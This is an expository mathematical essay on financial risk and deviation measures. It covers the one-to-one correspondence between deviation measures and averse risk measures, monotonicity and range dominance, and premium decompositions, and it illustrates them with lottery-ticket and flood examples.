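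A coherent measure can also stay at or above the mean without being averse. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe a rule for someone who knows the probabilities of a few broad sets of circumstances but not the probabilities within each. It takes the worst loss in each set and averages these, weighted by the known probabilities. They list the rule as regular, which isn't quite right, because it can equal the mean even when the loss isn't constant. If wet and dry years are equally likely, and the loss is 10 in every wet year and 0 in every dry one, the rule and the mean are both 5. The rule exceeds the mean only when the loss varies within a set.

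Whether the quantile fails also depends on the distribution of the losses. For a normal distribution, the 0.95-quantile is the mean plus about 1.645 standard deviations. As Föllmer and Weber point out, value-at-risk is therefore convex on a family of jointly normal positions if the level is at least 0.5. The mean plus standard deviation is also monotone on such a family. If one of two jointly normal losses never exceeds the other, their difference is a normal variable that never changes sign. This is possible only if the difference is constant, so the two losses have the same standard deviation.

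### Monotonicity in the definition

Artzner and colleagues made monotonicity one of their four properties, and researchers studying monetary risk measures have kept it. Föllmer and Schied explain in *Convex and coherent risk measures* that monotonicity means a position that pays more has less downside risk. According to Han and colleagues, monotonicity and cash additivity together let us interpret a risk measure as a capital requirement.

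The formula for required capital needs only cash additivity. Monotonicity makes the acceptance set defensible, since a supervisor who accepts one loss should accept any other that never costs more. The mean plus one standard deviation violates monotonicity. It gives the free lottery ticket T a risk of −1 + 3 = 2, so the owner would have to set aside 2 or give up a ticket that can never lose money.

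Rockafellar and Uryasev leave monotonicity out of the definition of a regular risk measure. They say they did this to include the mean plus standard deviation, which is not monotonic but has a long history and deep roots in classical statistics. It had to be part of the scheme, they write, "in particular for bringing out that deficiency". They still regard monotonicity and convexity as central to coherence, and would rather drop positive homogeneity from its definition. Grechuk and colleagues call monotonicity a "watershed requirement" for representing a risk measure through alternative probabilities.

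This reason is only half convincing. The regular definition excludes value-at-risk, yet people still discuss value-at-risk's defects. The finance literature also covers some measures that its own definition excludes. For example, Han and colleagues cite Filipović and Svindland (2008) on measures that are convex and cash additive but not monotone.

Rockafellar and Uryasev have a better, mathematical argument for leaving monotonicity out of the definition. Their one-to-one correspondence between deviation measures and risk measures requires aversity but not coherence. If the definition required monotonicity, the standard deviation would have no corresponding risk measure. Without that requirement, a regular measure may not rank losses sensibly, so anyone who uses one to set capital or choose between options has to check monotonicity separately.

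## Adding the expectation turns a deviation measure into a risk measure

Adding a sure loss leaves a deviation measure unchanged but raises both a risk measure and the mean by that loss. A deviation measure plus the mean therefore responds to sure losses as a risk measure should. Rockafellar and colleagues proved in 2006 that the other axioms carry over as well, and that the step can be reversed. Stated for losses, their theorem is that the formulas

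R(X) = D(X) + E[X]

D(X) = R(X − E[X]) = R(X) − E[X]

match deviation measures one-to-one with averse risk measures. The deviation measures are those that satisfy the four 2006 axioms. The risk measures are cash additive, positively homogeneous, subadditive and averse, but they need not be monotone.

In the second formula, deviation is the risk left after the owner has paid the average loss. The owner of the hazard H (a loss of 10 with probability 0.1) pays 1, and then faces a loss of 9 with probability 0.1 and a gain of 1 otherwise. The CVaR of that position at level 0.8 is 4, which is the CVaR deviation of H.

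Cash additivity makes R(X − E[X]) equal to R(X) − E[X]. The root mean square isn't cash additive, and the two expressions differ for H. The root mean square of H − 1 is 3, while subtracting 1 from the root mean square of H gives about 2.16.

### The proof, axiom by axiom

The proof uses three facts about the mean: E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y], E[λX] = λE[X], and E[c] = c for a constant c. It also requires every loss to have a finite mean, so that adding and subtracting E[X] makes sense even where D(X) is infinite.

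Suppose first that D is a deviation measure, and let R(X) = D(X) + E[X].

- Cash additivity comes from shift invariance: R(X + c) = D(X) + E[X] + c = R(X) + c.
- Positive homogeneity carries over: R(λX) = λD(X) + λE[X] = λR(X).
- So does subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ D(X) + D(Y) + E[X] + E[Y] = R(X) + R(Y).
- Aversity comes from positivity: R(X) − E[X] = D(X), which is above zero unless X is constant.

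Now suppose that R is an averse risk measure, and let D(X) = R(X) − E[X].

- Shift invariance comes from cash additivity: D(X + c) = R(X) + c − E[X] − c = D(X).
- Positive homogeneity carries over as before, and R(0) = 0 gives D(0) = 0.
- For subadditivity, D(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y) − E[X] − E[Y] = D(X) + D(Y). This step works because the mean of a sum is exactly the sum of the means.
- Positivity comes from aversity, since R(X) > E[X] for every non-constant X. For a constant, R(c) = c and so D(c) = 0.

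Subtracting E[X] reverses adding it, so two different deviation measures can't produce the same risk measure. It also follows that every averse risk measure R comes from a deviation measure, D(X) = R(X) − E[X].

This part of the theory is "easy to check", as Grechuk and colleagues say. The harder work was in the definitions. For instance, the positivity of D and the aversity of R are the same inequality with E[X] moved to the other side.

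### Without positive homogeneity

The 2006 theorem leaves out variance and the log-exponential measure because neither is positively homogeneous. The lecture slides *Risk Versus Deviation, Regret and Entropic Duality* (Rockafellar, 2010) state the correspondence for averse risk measures with or without that property. Rockafellar and Uryasev made the correspondence the first part of their Quadrangle Theorem. In this version, the same two formulas match regular deviation measures one-to-one with regular risk measures, and R is positively homogeneous exactly when D is.

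Convexity carries over between D and R in both directions because expectation is linear. To show that R is closed when D is, suppose that losses Xₙ converge to X and that R(Xₙ) ≤ c for every n. Then D(Xₙ) ≤ c − E[Xₙ]. Since the means converge to E[X], for any ε > 0 we have D(Xₙ) ≤ c − E[X] + ε for all large enough n. Because D is closed, D(X) has the same bound. This holds for every ε > 0, so D(X) ≤ c − E[X], which means R(X) ≤ c.

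Grechuk and colleagues extended the theorem to subregular measures, which can be insensitive to small variation. A subregular risk measure may equal the mean for an uncertain X, as long as R(λX) > E[λX] for some λ > 0. Since D(λX) = R(λX) − E[λX], this is equivalent to the condition on subregular deviations that D(λX) > 0 for some λ > 0. For example, the superexpectation deviation with threshold 2 is 0 for the free lottery ticket T, so its risk measure equals the mean of −1. For 3T, the deviation is 0.9, so the risk is −3 + 0.9 = −2.1, which is above the mean of −3.

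### Pairs of measures

H has a mean of 1 and T has a mean of −1. In the last two columns, the first number is the deviation and the result is the risk.

| Deviation measure | Matching risk measure | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Mean plus standard deviation | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Upper semideviation, root mean square | Mean plus upper semideviation | 2.85 + 1 = 3.85 | 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 |
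| CVaR deviation at 0.8 | CVaR at 0.8 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Upper range | Worst case | 9 + 1 = 10 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Variance | Mean plus variance | 9 + 1 = 10 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Log-exponential deviation | Log-exponential risk | 6.70 + 1 = 7.70 | 0.89 − 1 = −0.11 |
| Expectile deviation, K = 1 | Expectile, K = 1 | 0.82 + 1 = 1.82 | 0.47 − 1 = −0.53 |

Standard deviation and variance are familiar as deviation measures, and the theorem gives the corresponding risk measures. It also gives the deviation measures that correspond to CVaR and the worst case, which are more familiar as risk measures.

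The expectile in the last row is a risk measure whose definition doesn't mention spread. Grechuk and colleagues write it as the number C that solves

C − E[X] = E[max{0, X − C}] / K

where K is a positive number that the user chooses. With K = 1, C lies as far above the mean as the loss, on average, exceeds C. For H this gives C − 1 = 0.1 × (10 − C), so C is about 1.82. The expectile is always above the mean of an uncertain loss, since otherwise the right-hand side would be positive and the left-hand side would not. It is therefore averse, and subtracting the mean gives a deviation measure that few people would have thought of directly.

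Some operations are simpler on one side of the correspondence. If we double a deviation measure, we get another deviation measure. If we double a risk measure, a sure loss of 6 gets a risk of 12, so the result isn't a risk measure. The partner of λD is instead

λR(X) + (1 − λ)E[X]

With CVaR at 0.8 and λ = 2, the risk of H is 2 × 5 − 1 = 9. With λ = 3 it is 13, which is more than the largest loss the hazard can cause.

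If the weights add up to 1, adding the mean to a weighted average of deviation measures gives the same weighted average of the matching risk measures. For H, the standard deviation and the CVaR deviation average 3.5, and the two matching risk measures average 4.5, which is again higher by the mean.

### Monotonicity and aversity

A risk of 13 for a loss that never exceeds 10 violates monotonicity. The table's values of 2 and 8 for a ticket that can't lose money violate it too. The theorem doesn't rule out such results unless D also satisfies a further condition, range dominance: D(X) ≤ sup X − E[X].

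The theorem also doesn't give every reasonable risk measure a corresponding deviation measure. If R is the mean, then D(X) = 0 for every X, which violates positivity. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that the formulas still hold but call the result "not interesting". The subregular version doesn't help, because R(λX) equals E[λX] for every λ.

Rockafellar's 2010 slides give a second example, a rule that sets the risk of X to its value in one chosen scenario. The rule is coherent, and it matches the common practice of picking a best estimate of the future and optimising for it. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) objects that such a plan makes no provision for any other outcome. If the hazard doesn't strike in the chosen scenario, H has a risk of 0, and subtracting the mean leaves a "deviation" of −1.

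### Why subtract the mean?

The median also describes the level of a loss, and like the mean, it rises by c when we add a constant c to the loss. For any cash-additive rule m, the difference R(X) − m(X) is shift invariant because the constant cancels, but a deviation measure must satisfy other axioms too.

Take three equally likely states of the world. Loss X is 1 in the first two states and 0 in the third, while Y is 1 in the first and third and 0 in the second. Let R be the worst case, and subtract the median instead of the mean:

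| Loss | Values in the three states | Worst case | Median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X + Y | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The difference is 0 for each of the uncertain losses X and Y, which violates positivity, and 1 for their sum, which violates subadditivity. A larger R can restore positivity without restoring subadditivity. If R is the mean plus 1.5 standard deviations, R(X) minus the median is always positive for an uncertain loss, because the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. But the differences are then about 0.37 for X, 0.37 for Y and 1.04 for X + Y, which still violates subadditivity.

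The median of the sum, 1, is less than the sum of the medians, 2. In other cases it is greater, and then adding the median to a deviation measure can give two losses together a higher value than the sum of their separate values. If X is 1 only in the first state and Y is 1 only in the second, both medians are 0 but the median of the sum is 1. Standard deviation plus median is 0.47 for each loss, or 0.94 in total, but 1.47 for the two together.

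A linear centre avoids both problems, because its value for a sum equals the sum of its values for the terms. If it also maps each constant to itself, it has every property of the mean that the proof uses.

If the centre must also be law invariant, it must be the mean. Let L be a linear, law-invariant centre, and suppose that H depends on ten equally likely states, with the loss of 10 in one of them. Moving the loss to each state in turn gives ten versions of H. All ten have the same distribution, so L gives them the same value. Their sum is a sure loss of 10, so 10 × L(H) = 10 and L(H) = 1, which is the mean.

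*Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean* (Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues, 2020) proves a much stronger result. Under mild continuity assumptions, a law-invariant convex functional that is linear along the direction of just one non-constant variable with non-zero mean must be the expectation, up to rescaling and adding a constant. If the functional also maps every constant to itself, it must be exactly the expectation. The result does not apply to CVaR, which is not linear along any such direction. For example, the CVaR of tH at level 0.8 is 5t when t is positive but 0 when t is negative.

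Although this uniqueness is welcome when choosing a centre, it is a hazard when designing a risk measure. *A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals* (2026) points out that a seemingly harmless condition may unintentionally make the measure depend only on the mean.

### The split depends on the reference probability

Law invariance already assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Without law invariance, the mean under any other probability measure is also a linear centre and may work just as well.

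Suppose that H is flood damage and that a bank uses a flood probability of 0.1 to calculate the CVaR of H at level 0.8, which gives 5. Someone else puts the flood probability at q and subtracts the mean under that belief, 10q, from the bank's figure. The risk remains 5 for every q, but it splits into a level of 1 and a deviation of 4 when q = 0.1, a level of 2 and a deviation of 3 when q = 0.2, and a level of 4 and a deviation of 1 when q = 0.4.

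CVaR minus the mean under q is a deviation measure only for some values of q. If flood and no flood are the only two possibilities, every uncertain loss is a constant plus a positive multiple of either H or −H, so it is enough to check those two. The CVaR of −H is 0 and its mean under q is −10q, so H has a deviation of 5 − 10q and −H has a deviation of 10q. Both are positive exactly when q is between 0 and 0.5. With q = 0.6, H would have a deviation of −1.

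The dependence on q is clearest for the worst case, where the risk depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are. Two people who disagree about the chance of a flood can therefore agree that the risk of H is 10. But if one puts the probability at 0.1 and the other at 0.5, they will calculate deviations of 9 and 5. Rockafellar and Uryasev similarly observe that when their rule averages worst losses across broad sets of circumstances, only the deviation requires the average loss within each set.

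Artzner and colleagues defined coherent risk measures without fixing a reference probability. Their framework lets us say how risky a position is, but not how much of the risk comes from the expected loss and how much from the spread around it. In the 2007 tutorial, Rockafellar describes the reference probability as possibly "just a way to begin", because the theory goes on to consider alternatives. That description fits its role in many risk measures, but a deviation measure obtained by subtracting the mean still needs a reference probability to define that mean.

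### Splitting a premium without a reference probability

Insurers split prices in much the same way when they describe a premium as expected claims plus a safety loading. Nendel, Riedel and Schmeck (2020), in *A decomposition of general premium principles into risk and deviation*, asked what remains of this split if nobody knows the probabilities. They start from a premium rule Π with two properties. Adding a sure loss raises the premium by that amount, and the premium is 0 for no loss and never negative for a claim that can only cost money. They prove that every such rule has the form

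Π(X) = M(X) + D(X)

where M is monotone and cash additive, and D is shift invariant, never negative, and zero for constants. The whole premium now plays the part of R, and M, which they call the risk measure, replaces the mean. Their D satisfies weaker conditions than a 2006 deviation measure, since it need not be convex and may be zero for an uncertain loss.

The split is not unique, but one split has the largest possible M and the smallest possible D. Its M(X) is the greatest lower bound of the premiums Π(Z) over all contracts Z that pay at least X in every outcome. No split can have a larger M(X). For every such Z, monotonicity gives M(X) ≤ M(Z), and M(Z) ≤ Π(Z) since D is never negative.

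Suppose that an insurer charges the mean plus one standard deviation:

| Prospect | Premium | Split using the mean | Split using the largest M |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 4 | 1 + 3 | 4 + 0 |
| T | 2 | −1 + 3 | 0 + 2 |

No cheaper contract covers H, so the largest M is the full premium of 4. Insuring the ticket costs 2, but a free contract that pays nothing already covers it, so the smallest deviation is 2.

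The smallest deviation measures how much the insurer overcharges compared with its own price for better cover. Nendel and colleagues describe it as measuring a claim's "pure fluctuations", but this doesn't fit the table well, because H fluctuates and gets 0. The smallest deviation is zero for every loss exactly when the premium rule is monotone. The mean plus half the mean absolute deviation is monotone, so it has no deviation left in this split, even though it includes an explicit loading for spread.

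In another of their results, if the premium is the mean plus θ times the average distance from the median, with θ at least 1, the largest M is CVaR at level θ/(1 + θ). With θ = 4, the level is 0.8. The premium is then 5 for H and 3 for T, and the CVaR is 5 for H and 0 for T.

When the premium rule is convex and positively homogeneous, the premium can again be split using reference probabilities. Nendel and colleagues call a probability model plausible if the premium is never below the expected loss under it. Under each plausible model, the premium splits into an expected loss and a deviation, and the smallest deviation of X is the lowest of these deviations. The model that gives the lowest deviation can differ from one loss to another. For example, if the premium is the mean plus one standard deviation and the only outcomes are flood and no flood, every flood probability from 0 to 0.4 is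 plausible. The deviation of H is smallest at a flood probability of 0.4, where it equals 0, while the deviation of −H is smallest at a flood probability of 0, where it equals 2.

The 2006 theorem avoids this ambiguity by fixing the probability in advance. For many premium rules, that probability must be among the plausible ones. Nendel and colleagues show that a convex, law-invariant premium is never below the mean, given a continuity condition and a probability space that we can divide finely enough. We can see why from the ten versions of H, whose average is a sure loss of 1, with a premium of 1. By convexity, this premium is at most the average of the ten versions' premiums. Law invariance makes those premiums equal, so the premium for H is at least 1, which is its mean.

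## When the sum ranks a better prospect as worse

The mean plus standard deviation gives the free lottery ticket T a risk of −1 + 3 = 2, which ranks it as worse than having nothing. A bigger prize raises the risk further. If the ticket pays w with the same chance of 0.1, the risk is −0.1w + 0.3w = 0.2w, or 200,000 for a prize of a million.

The failure is worst when someone judges a small gamble on its own, because the ticket adds less to the standard deviation when its owner already carries other risks. Suppose the owner faces an independent loss with standard deviation s. Variances of independent losses add, so taking the ticket raises the standard deviation from s to √(s² + 9) and lowers the mean by 1. Once s is above 4, the standard deviation rises by less than 1, so the sum falls and taking the ticket ranks as the better choice.

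### A risk above the worst possible loss

T can never cost more than 0, yet its risk is 2. Any rule that breaks monotonicity in this way gives some loss a risk above its own worst case, and the converse holds too. If R(X) = D(X) + E[X], then R is monotone exactly when D is range dominated:

D(X) ≤ sup X − E[X] for every X

Adding E[X] to both sides of D(X) ≤ sup X − E[X] gives R(X) ≤ sup X. One direction of the equivalence follows directly from monotonicity. If R is monotone, then R(X) ≤ R(sup X) = sup X, because X never exceeds the constant sup X.

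For the other direction, suppose that R(X) ≤ sup X for every X, and let X be a loss that never exceeds Y. Then X is Y plus the difference X − Y, which is never positive. If R is subadditive,

R(X) ≤ R(Y) + R(X − Y) ≤ R(Y) + sup(X − Y) ≤ R(Y)

Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin proved this in 2006 for positively homogeneous measures. Grechuk and colleagues state it for all subregular measures, which need not be subadditive. The proof can then use convexity instead. For any λ between 0 and 1, λX is a weighted average of Y, with weight λ, and the never-positive variable λ(X − Y)/(1 − λ), with weight 1 − λ. The second variable has a risk of at most 0, so R(λX) ≤ λR(Y). As λ approaches 1, λX approaches X, and closedness gives R(X) ≤ R(Y).

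In *A composition between risk and deviation measures*, Righi calls the condition R(X) ≤ sup X "Limitedness" and gives the same proof for subadditive measures. The paper's proof for convex measures has a gap. It writes the better prospect as a weighted average of the worse one and a prospect that never makes a loss, which is impossible if the better and worse prospects have the same positive loss in some outcome. The argument with λX avoids this problem.

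The condition limits the deviation of H to 9, because H has a mean of 1 and a worst case of 10, but it limits the deviation of T to 0 − (−1) = 1. Both have a standard deviation of 3, so the mean plus λ standard deviations exceeds the worst case of H only when λ is above 3, but exceeds the worst case of T whenever λ is above 1/3. An outcome far below the mean is good, but it raises the standard deviation without raising the worst case.

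### How large a multiple is safe?

Using a third of the standard deviation would repair the rule for T, but not for a rarer prize. Take a ticket that pays w with chance p. Its standard deviation is w√(p(1 − p)) and its room is pw, so the ratio of the two is

√((1 − p)/p)

For a free ticket with a single fixed prize, the ratio of the standard deviation to the expected winnings is 1 if the chance of winning is even, 3 if it is one in ten and about 10 if it is one in a hundred. The ratio has no upper limit, so if D is any positive multiple λ of the standard deviation, R ranks some free tickets as worse than no ticket. This happens whenever the chance of winning is below λ²/(1 + λ²). With λ = 0.1, for example, the rule rejects free tickets that win less often than once in 101 draws.

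If there are only n equally likely states of the world, no prize can have a probability below 1/n, and multiples up to 1/√(n − 1) are safe. To see this, let W = sup X − X, the nonnegative amount by which X falls short of its worst case. Its mean m is the room, and it has the same standard deviation as X. For a given mean, the average of W² is largest when W is zero in every state but one, where it equals nm. That average is then nm², so the variance is at most nm² − m² = (n − 1)m².

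With ten states the limit is 1/3, which is the limit for T. With 500 past trading days as equally likely states, it is about 0.045. A tail criterion that adds less than a twentieth of a standard deviation to the mean is hardly cautious, and the limit falls further as more days are included.

Variance is even worse, because it grows with the square of the prize. If λ is the coefficient on the variance, a ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning a prize w has a risk of 0.09λw² − 0.1w. This is positive for every prize above about 1.11/λ, so for any positive λ, two states are enough to make the sum rank a ticket as worse than no ticket.

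Other deviation measures have a limit that doesn't depend on the number of states. In the table, the largest safe multiple is the largest λ for which λD + E is monotone when events can be arbitrarily rare. The second column gives the value for T, where the room is 1.

| Deviation measure | Value for T | Largest safe multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3 | none |
| Half-range | 5 | none |
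| Symmetrised CVaR deviation at 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Upper semideviation, root mean square | 0.95 | 1 |
| Gini deviation | 0.9 | 1 |
| CVaR deviation at 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper range | 1 | 1 |
| Expectile deviation, K = 1 | 0.47 | 2 |

The mean plus the Gini deviation is monotone because it equals the expected value of the larger of two independent copies of X, which can't rise when X falls. For H, this is 10 times the chance that at least one copy equals 10, or 10 × 0.19 = 1.9.

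Han and colleagues call a law-invariant deviation measure range-normalised if its largest safe multiple is 1, meaning that the ratio of D(X) to sup X − E[X] has a least upper bound of 1 over all non-constant losses. CVaR deviation and half the mean absolute deviation are range-normalised. No rescaling makes standard deviation range-normalised. The expectile deviation with K = 1 becomes range-normalised when doubled.

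At the largest safe multiple, a prospect that can only gain may tie with having nothing. CVaR at 0.8 does this with T, whose worst fifth of outcomes contains no win. A smaller multiple breaks the tie. If D is range dominated and λ is below 1, then

λD(X) + E[X] ≤ λ sup X + (1 − λ)E[X]

For a prospect that never produces a loss and sometimes produces a gain, the right-hand side is strictly negative. With half the CVaR deviation, T has risk −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Applying the same inequality to X − Y in the monotonicity proof shows that if X is never above Y and sometimes below it, X has a strictly lower risk than Y, provided the risk of Y is finite. The drawback is that hazards also get lower risk values. H now gets 3 instead of 5.

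### Penalties above and below the mean

Most of the symmetric measures in the table, though not the Gini deviation, have safe multiples below 1 or none at all, which raises the question of how heavily a criterion may penalise good surprises. The 2006 paper answers it for a large family. Let a ≥ 0 be the penalty on each unit of loss above the mean and b ≥ 0 the penalty on each unit below it, with at least one of them positive. Combine the penalised distances with an exponent r of at least 1:

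D(X) = (E[(a·max{0, X − E[X]} + b·max{0, E[X] − X})ʳ])^(1/r)

With a = b = 1, r = 1 gives the mean absolute deviation and r = 2 gives the standard deviation. As r grows without limit, D approaches the largest penalised distance. (These are the Lᵖ norms of mathematics, with the exponent renamed because p is already the chance of winning.)

Stated for losses, the classification is that D is range dominated in just two cases:

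- r = 1 and a + b ≤ 1
- r > 1, b = 0 and a ≤ 1

A plain average of distances may therefore penalise good surprises, within limits. Any exponent above 1 rules this out completely.

Lottery tickets show why. Let the ticket win with chance p and pay 1/p, so that its mean loss is −1 and its room is 1, as for T. Without a win, the outcome is 1 above the mean. With a win, it is (1 − p)/p below. The deviation raised to the power r is

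aʳ(1 − p) + bʳ(1 − p)ʳ / pʳ⁻¹

If r > 1, b must be 0, because any b > 0 makes the second term grow without limit as p shrinks. The rest of the expression then approaches aʳ, so a can be at most 1. If r = 1, the expression is (a + b)(1 − p), so a + b can be at most 1.

These conditions are also sufficient. No outcome is further above the mean than the worst case, so an average of upward distances, with any exponent r, is at most sup X − E[X]. For r = 1, the upward and downward distances have the same average, so D is (a + b) times that average.

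For the mean absolute deviation, a + b = 2. Adding the full deviation to the mean gives T a risk of −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, so the full deviation fails. Half the deviation passes, giving T a risk of −0.1 and H a risk of 1.9.

*MAD Risk Parity Portfolios* (Ararat, Cesarone and colleagues, 2021) wrongly calls the full mean absolute deviation range dominated and concludes that adding it to the mean gives a coherent risk measure. In terms of losses, the paper's argument assumes that no outcome is further from the mean than the worst case is. T is a counterexample, because winning puts the outcome 9 below the mean, while the worst case is only 1 above it. The paper's claim that half the measure is range dominated is correct, but it needs the argument about upward distances instead.

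The mistake doesn't affect their portfolio method, which divides a portfolio so that each asset contributes equally to the deviation itself. Ararat and colleagues note that, without short sales, such a portfolio is unique if the measure is positive, convex and positively homogeneous. The full mean absolute deviation has all three properties for non-constant returns. But someone who used the mean plus that deviation as a capital requirement would run into the problem with T.

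Halving the standard deviation does not solve the problem, but counting only losses above the mean does. The root-mean-square upper semideviation has r = 2, a = 1 and b = 0, so adding it to the mean gives a coherent measure. *A composition between risk and deviation measures* cites Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999) and Fischer (2003) for detailed studies of such measures. The limit on a still applies. With 1.1 times the upper semideviation, T gets −1 + 1.04 = 0.04, so the free ticket again ranks as worse than no ticket.

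Even at a = 1, the measure puts very little weight on rare gains. A free ticket with a one in a thousand chance of winning a million has an expected gain of 1,000, but its upper semideviation is about 999.50, so its risk is only −0.50. An owner who followed the rule would sell the ticket for anything above 50 cents. Monotonicity prevents a pure gain from counting as a harm, but it doesn't guarantee that the gain is valued sensibly.

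### Letting the weight depend on the deviation

Scaling D treats small and large deviations alike. A criterion could instead apply a function g to the deviation before adding the mean, for example to ignore small deviations and charge for large ones:

U(X) = g(D(X)) + E[X]

Han and colleagues determined which functions g work. They started from a broader class, U(X) = V(E[X], D(X)), where V increases or stays level as either argument grows, gives a constant its own value, and doesn't ignore the deviation altogether. Here D is finite and law invariant, and the probability space has no indivisible lumps of probability. Their theorem says that U is monotone and cash additive exactly when, after any necessary rescaling of D, three conditions hold:

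- D is range-normalised.
- U has the form g(D(X)) + E[X].
- g starts at g(0) = 0, isn't constant, never decreases, and never rises faster than its argument.

The last part of the third condition means that g(d + a) − g(d) ≤ a for all d ≥ 0 and a > 0. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz.

The form of U follows from cash additivity, which requires the value of X to equal E[X] plus the value of the centred loss X − E[X]. The centred loss has mean zero and deviation D(X), so its value is V(0, D(X)), and therefore g(d) = V(0, d).

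To see that these functions g are monotone criteria, let X never exceed Y. If D(X) ≤ D(Y), then both terms of U are at most as large for X as for Y. If D(X) is the larger of the two, the limit on the slope of g and the monotonicity of D + E give

g(D(X)) − g(D(Y)) ≤ D(X) − D(Y) ≤ E[Y] − E[X]

so U(X) ≤ U(Y) in this case too.

An example with CVaR deviation at 0.8 shows that the slope limit is also necessary. The prospect T + 1 has mean 0 and deviation 1. Adding a second free claim on the same winning draw gives 2T + 1, which has mean −1 and deviation 2, and its loss is never larger. Monotonicity therefore requires g(2) − 1 ≤ g(1). If g rose by more than 1 between deviations 1 and 2, the prospect with the extra claim would rank as worse.

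The remaining step rules out deviation measures for which the ratio to the room is unbounded, and it settles the case of standard deviation. Take any loss X with mean m, and a small amount ε > 0. If the ratio is unbounded, some ticket-like prospect Y has the same mean, never costs more than m + ε, and has a deviation at least as large as that of X. Then

U(X) ≤ U(Y) ≤ m + ε

This holds for every ε, so U(X) can't exceed the mean. It can't be below the mean either, because V never decreases with the deviation. U(X) would therefore have to equal the mean, which doesn't depend on D.

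So if events can be arbitrarily rare, no choice of g makes a criterion based on the mean and standard deviation monotone. The result applies to hard limits on the standard deviation as well as to penalties. For example, an investor who minimises expected loss subject to a standard deviation of at most 2 must turn down T, whose standard deviation is 3, but is allowed to do nothing. Maccheroni and others (2009) made mean-variance preferences monotone by changing the criterion so that it no longer depends only on the mean and variance.

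For a function that does work, take the CVaR deviation at 0.8 and let g(x) = max{0, x − 2}. The criterion judges losses with a deviation of up to 2 by their mean alone and charges only for the excess:

| Prospect | Mean | CVaR deviation | g | U | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2H | 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The free ticket now receives its full expected value. The criterion isn't subadditive, since 2H has a risk of 8 while two separate copies of H have a total risk of 6. Two subsidiaries that each held H would therefore report less total risk than a parent company reporting the combined position. Value-at-risk is easy to exploit through the same loophole. Here the gain from splitting a position between two subsidiaries is bounded, because U is never more than 2 below CVaR, but the allowance of 2 applies to each subsidiary, so the bound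 grows with their number.

Han and colleagues show that U is coherent exactly when g is a straight line, and a convex risk measure exactly when g is convex. The threshold function is convex, so U still never penalises a blend. The cap g(x) = min{x, 2} is not convex, so U can penalise one. Under this cap, the position H − 3, with mean −2 and deviation 4, has risk −2 + 2 = 0. Half of that position has mean −1 and deviation 2, so its risk is −1 + 2 = 1. Under a rule that accepts risks up to 0, the owner may hold the whole position but not half of it.

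The capped criterion is monotone and, like every U in the theorem, respects second-order stochastic dominance. But it can still penalise a smaller position, which makes it hard to defend as a capital rule. A convex g is safer if diversification matters.

Han and colleagues tried a smooth convex version on 40 large American stocks from 2016 to 2023, rebalancing the portfolio every month. They used CVaR deviation at 0.9 and

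g(x) = x + (exp(−βx) − 1)/β

When β is small, g penalises small deviations less, and as β grows, U approaches CVaR. With β = 1 the portfolio returned 9.28 per cent a year with a volatility of 19.92 per cent. Minimising CVaR gave a return of 8.41 per cent and a volatility of 12.10 per cent. With β = 30 the return was 9.14 per cent and the volatility 12.26 per cent, the best ratio of excess return to volatility among the settings they tried. They decline to generalise from a single dataset, which is justified because the differences in return are small.

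A flatter g also makes the criterion easier to estimate. In their simulations with β = 1 and normally distributed losses, the variance of the estimate was about 23 per cent lower than for CVaR at the same level. With a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, it was about half that of CVaR. The estimate is steadier because the criterion reacts less to the deviation, which also makes it less responsive to tail risk.

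### Adding a deviation to CVaR

All these criteria start from the mean. Someone who already uses CVaR might want to add a deviation to that instead, since CVaR averages the losses in the tail without regard to how they are spread. Righi and Ceretta (2015), in *Shortfall Deviation Risk*, propose a measure that does so by penalising losses beyond CVaR. With c for the CVaR of X at level α, it is

c + α^β · √E[(max{0, X − c})²]

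They allow other exponents in place of the square. The user chooses β ≥ 0, and β = 0 gives the penalty its full weight of 1. These three losses have the same mean, 1, and the same CVaR at 0.8:

| Loss | CVaR at 0.8 | Penalty | Shortfall deviation risk, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with chance 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| H: 10 with chance 0.1 | 5 | 1.58 | 6.58 |
| 100 with chance 0.01 | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |

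The penalty distinguishes losses that have the same CVaR at this level. A higher CVaR level would also separate them. At 0.95 the three values are 5, 10 and 20.

Righi's later paper, *A composition between risk and deviation measures*, gives a general test for such sums. If ρ is a coherent risk measure and D a deviation measure, then ρ + D is coherent exactly when it never exceeds the worst possible loss, which means that D(X) is at most sup X − ρ(X) for every X.

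The paper adds that D must then be range dominated. This holds if ρ is never below the mean, but not for every coherent ρ. Suppose ρ is the mean according to a forecaster who puts the chance of a flood at 0.05 instead of the true 0.1. Then the flood hazard H has ρ(H) = 0.5. A deviation of 9.5 raises the sum to the worst case of 10, which is allowed, but range dominance would limit the deviation to 9.

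CVaR causes a more serious difficulty because it can already equal the worst possible loss, as it does for T at level 0.8, where both are 0. A deviation measure must be positive for T, so the sum would be positive for a ticket that never costs anything. The same happens at any level α above 0, with a ticket whose chance of winning is at most α. Adding any positive multiple of a deviation measure in the 2006 sense to CVaR therefore breaks monotonicity, however small the multiple.

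Shortfall deviation risk avoids this problem because its penalty isn't a deviation measure. For T the penalty is 0. Righi and Ceretta state that the penalty satisfies all the axioms, but Righi's later paper corrects this by showing that it isn't subadditive. For example, at level 0.9, each of two independent copies of H has a CVaR of 10, equal to its worst case, and so a penalty of 0. Together they lose 20 with chance 0.01 and 10 with chance 0.18, which gives a CVaR of 11 and a penalty of √(0.01 × 9²) = 0.9.

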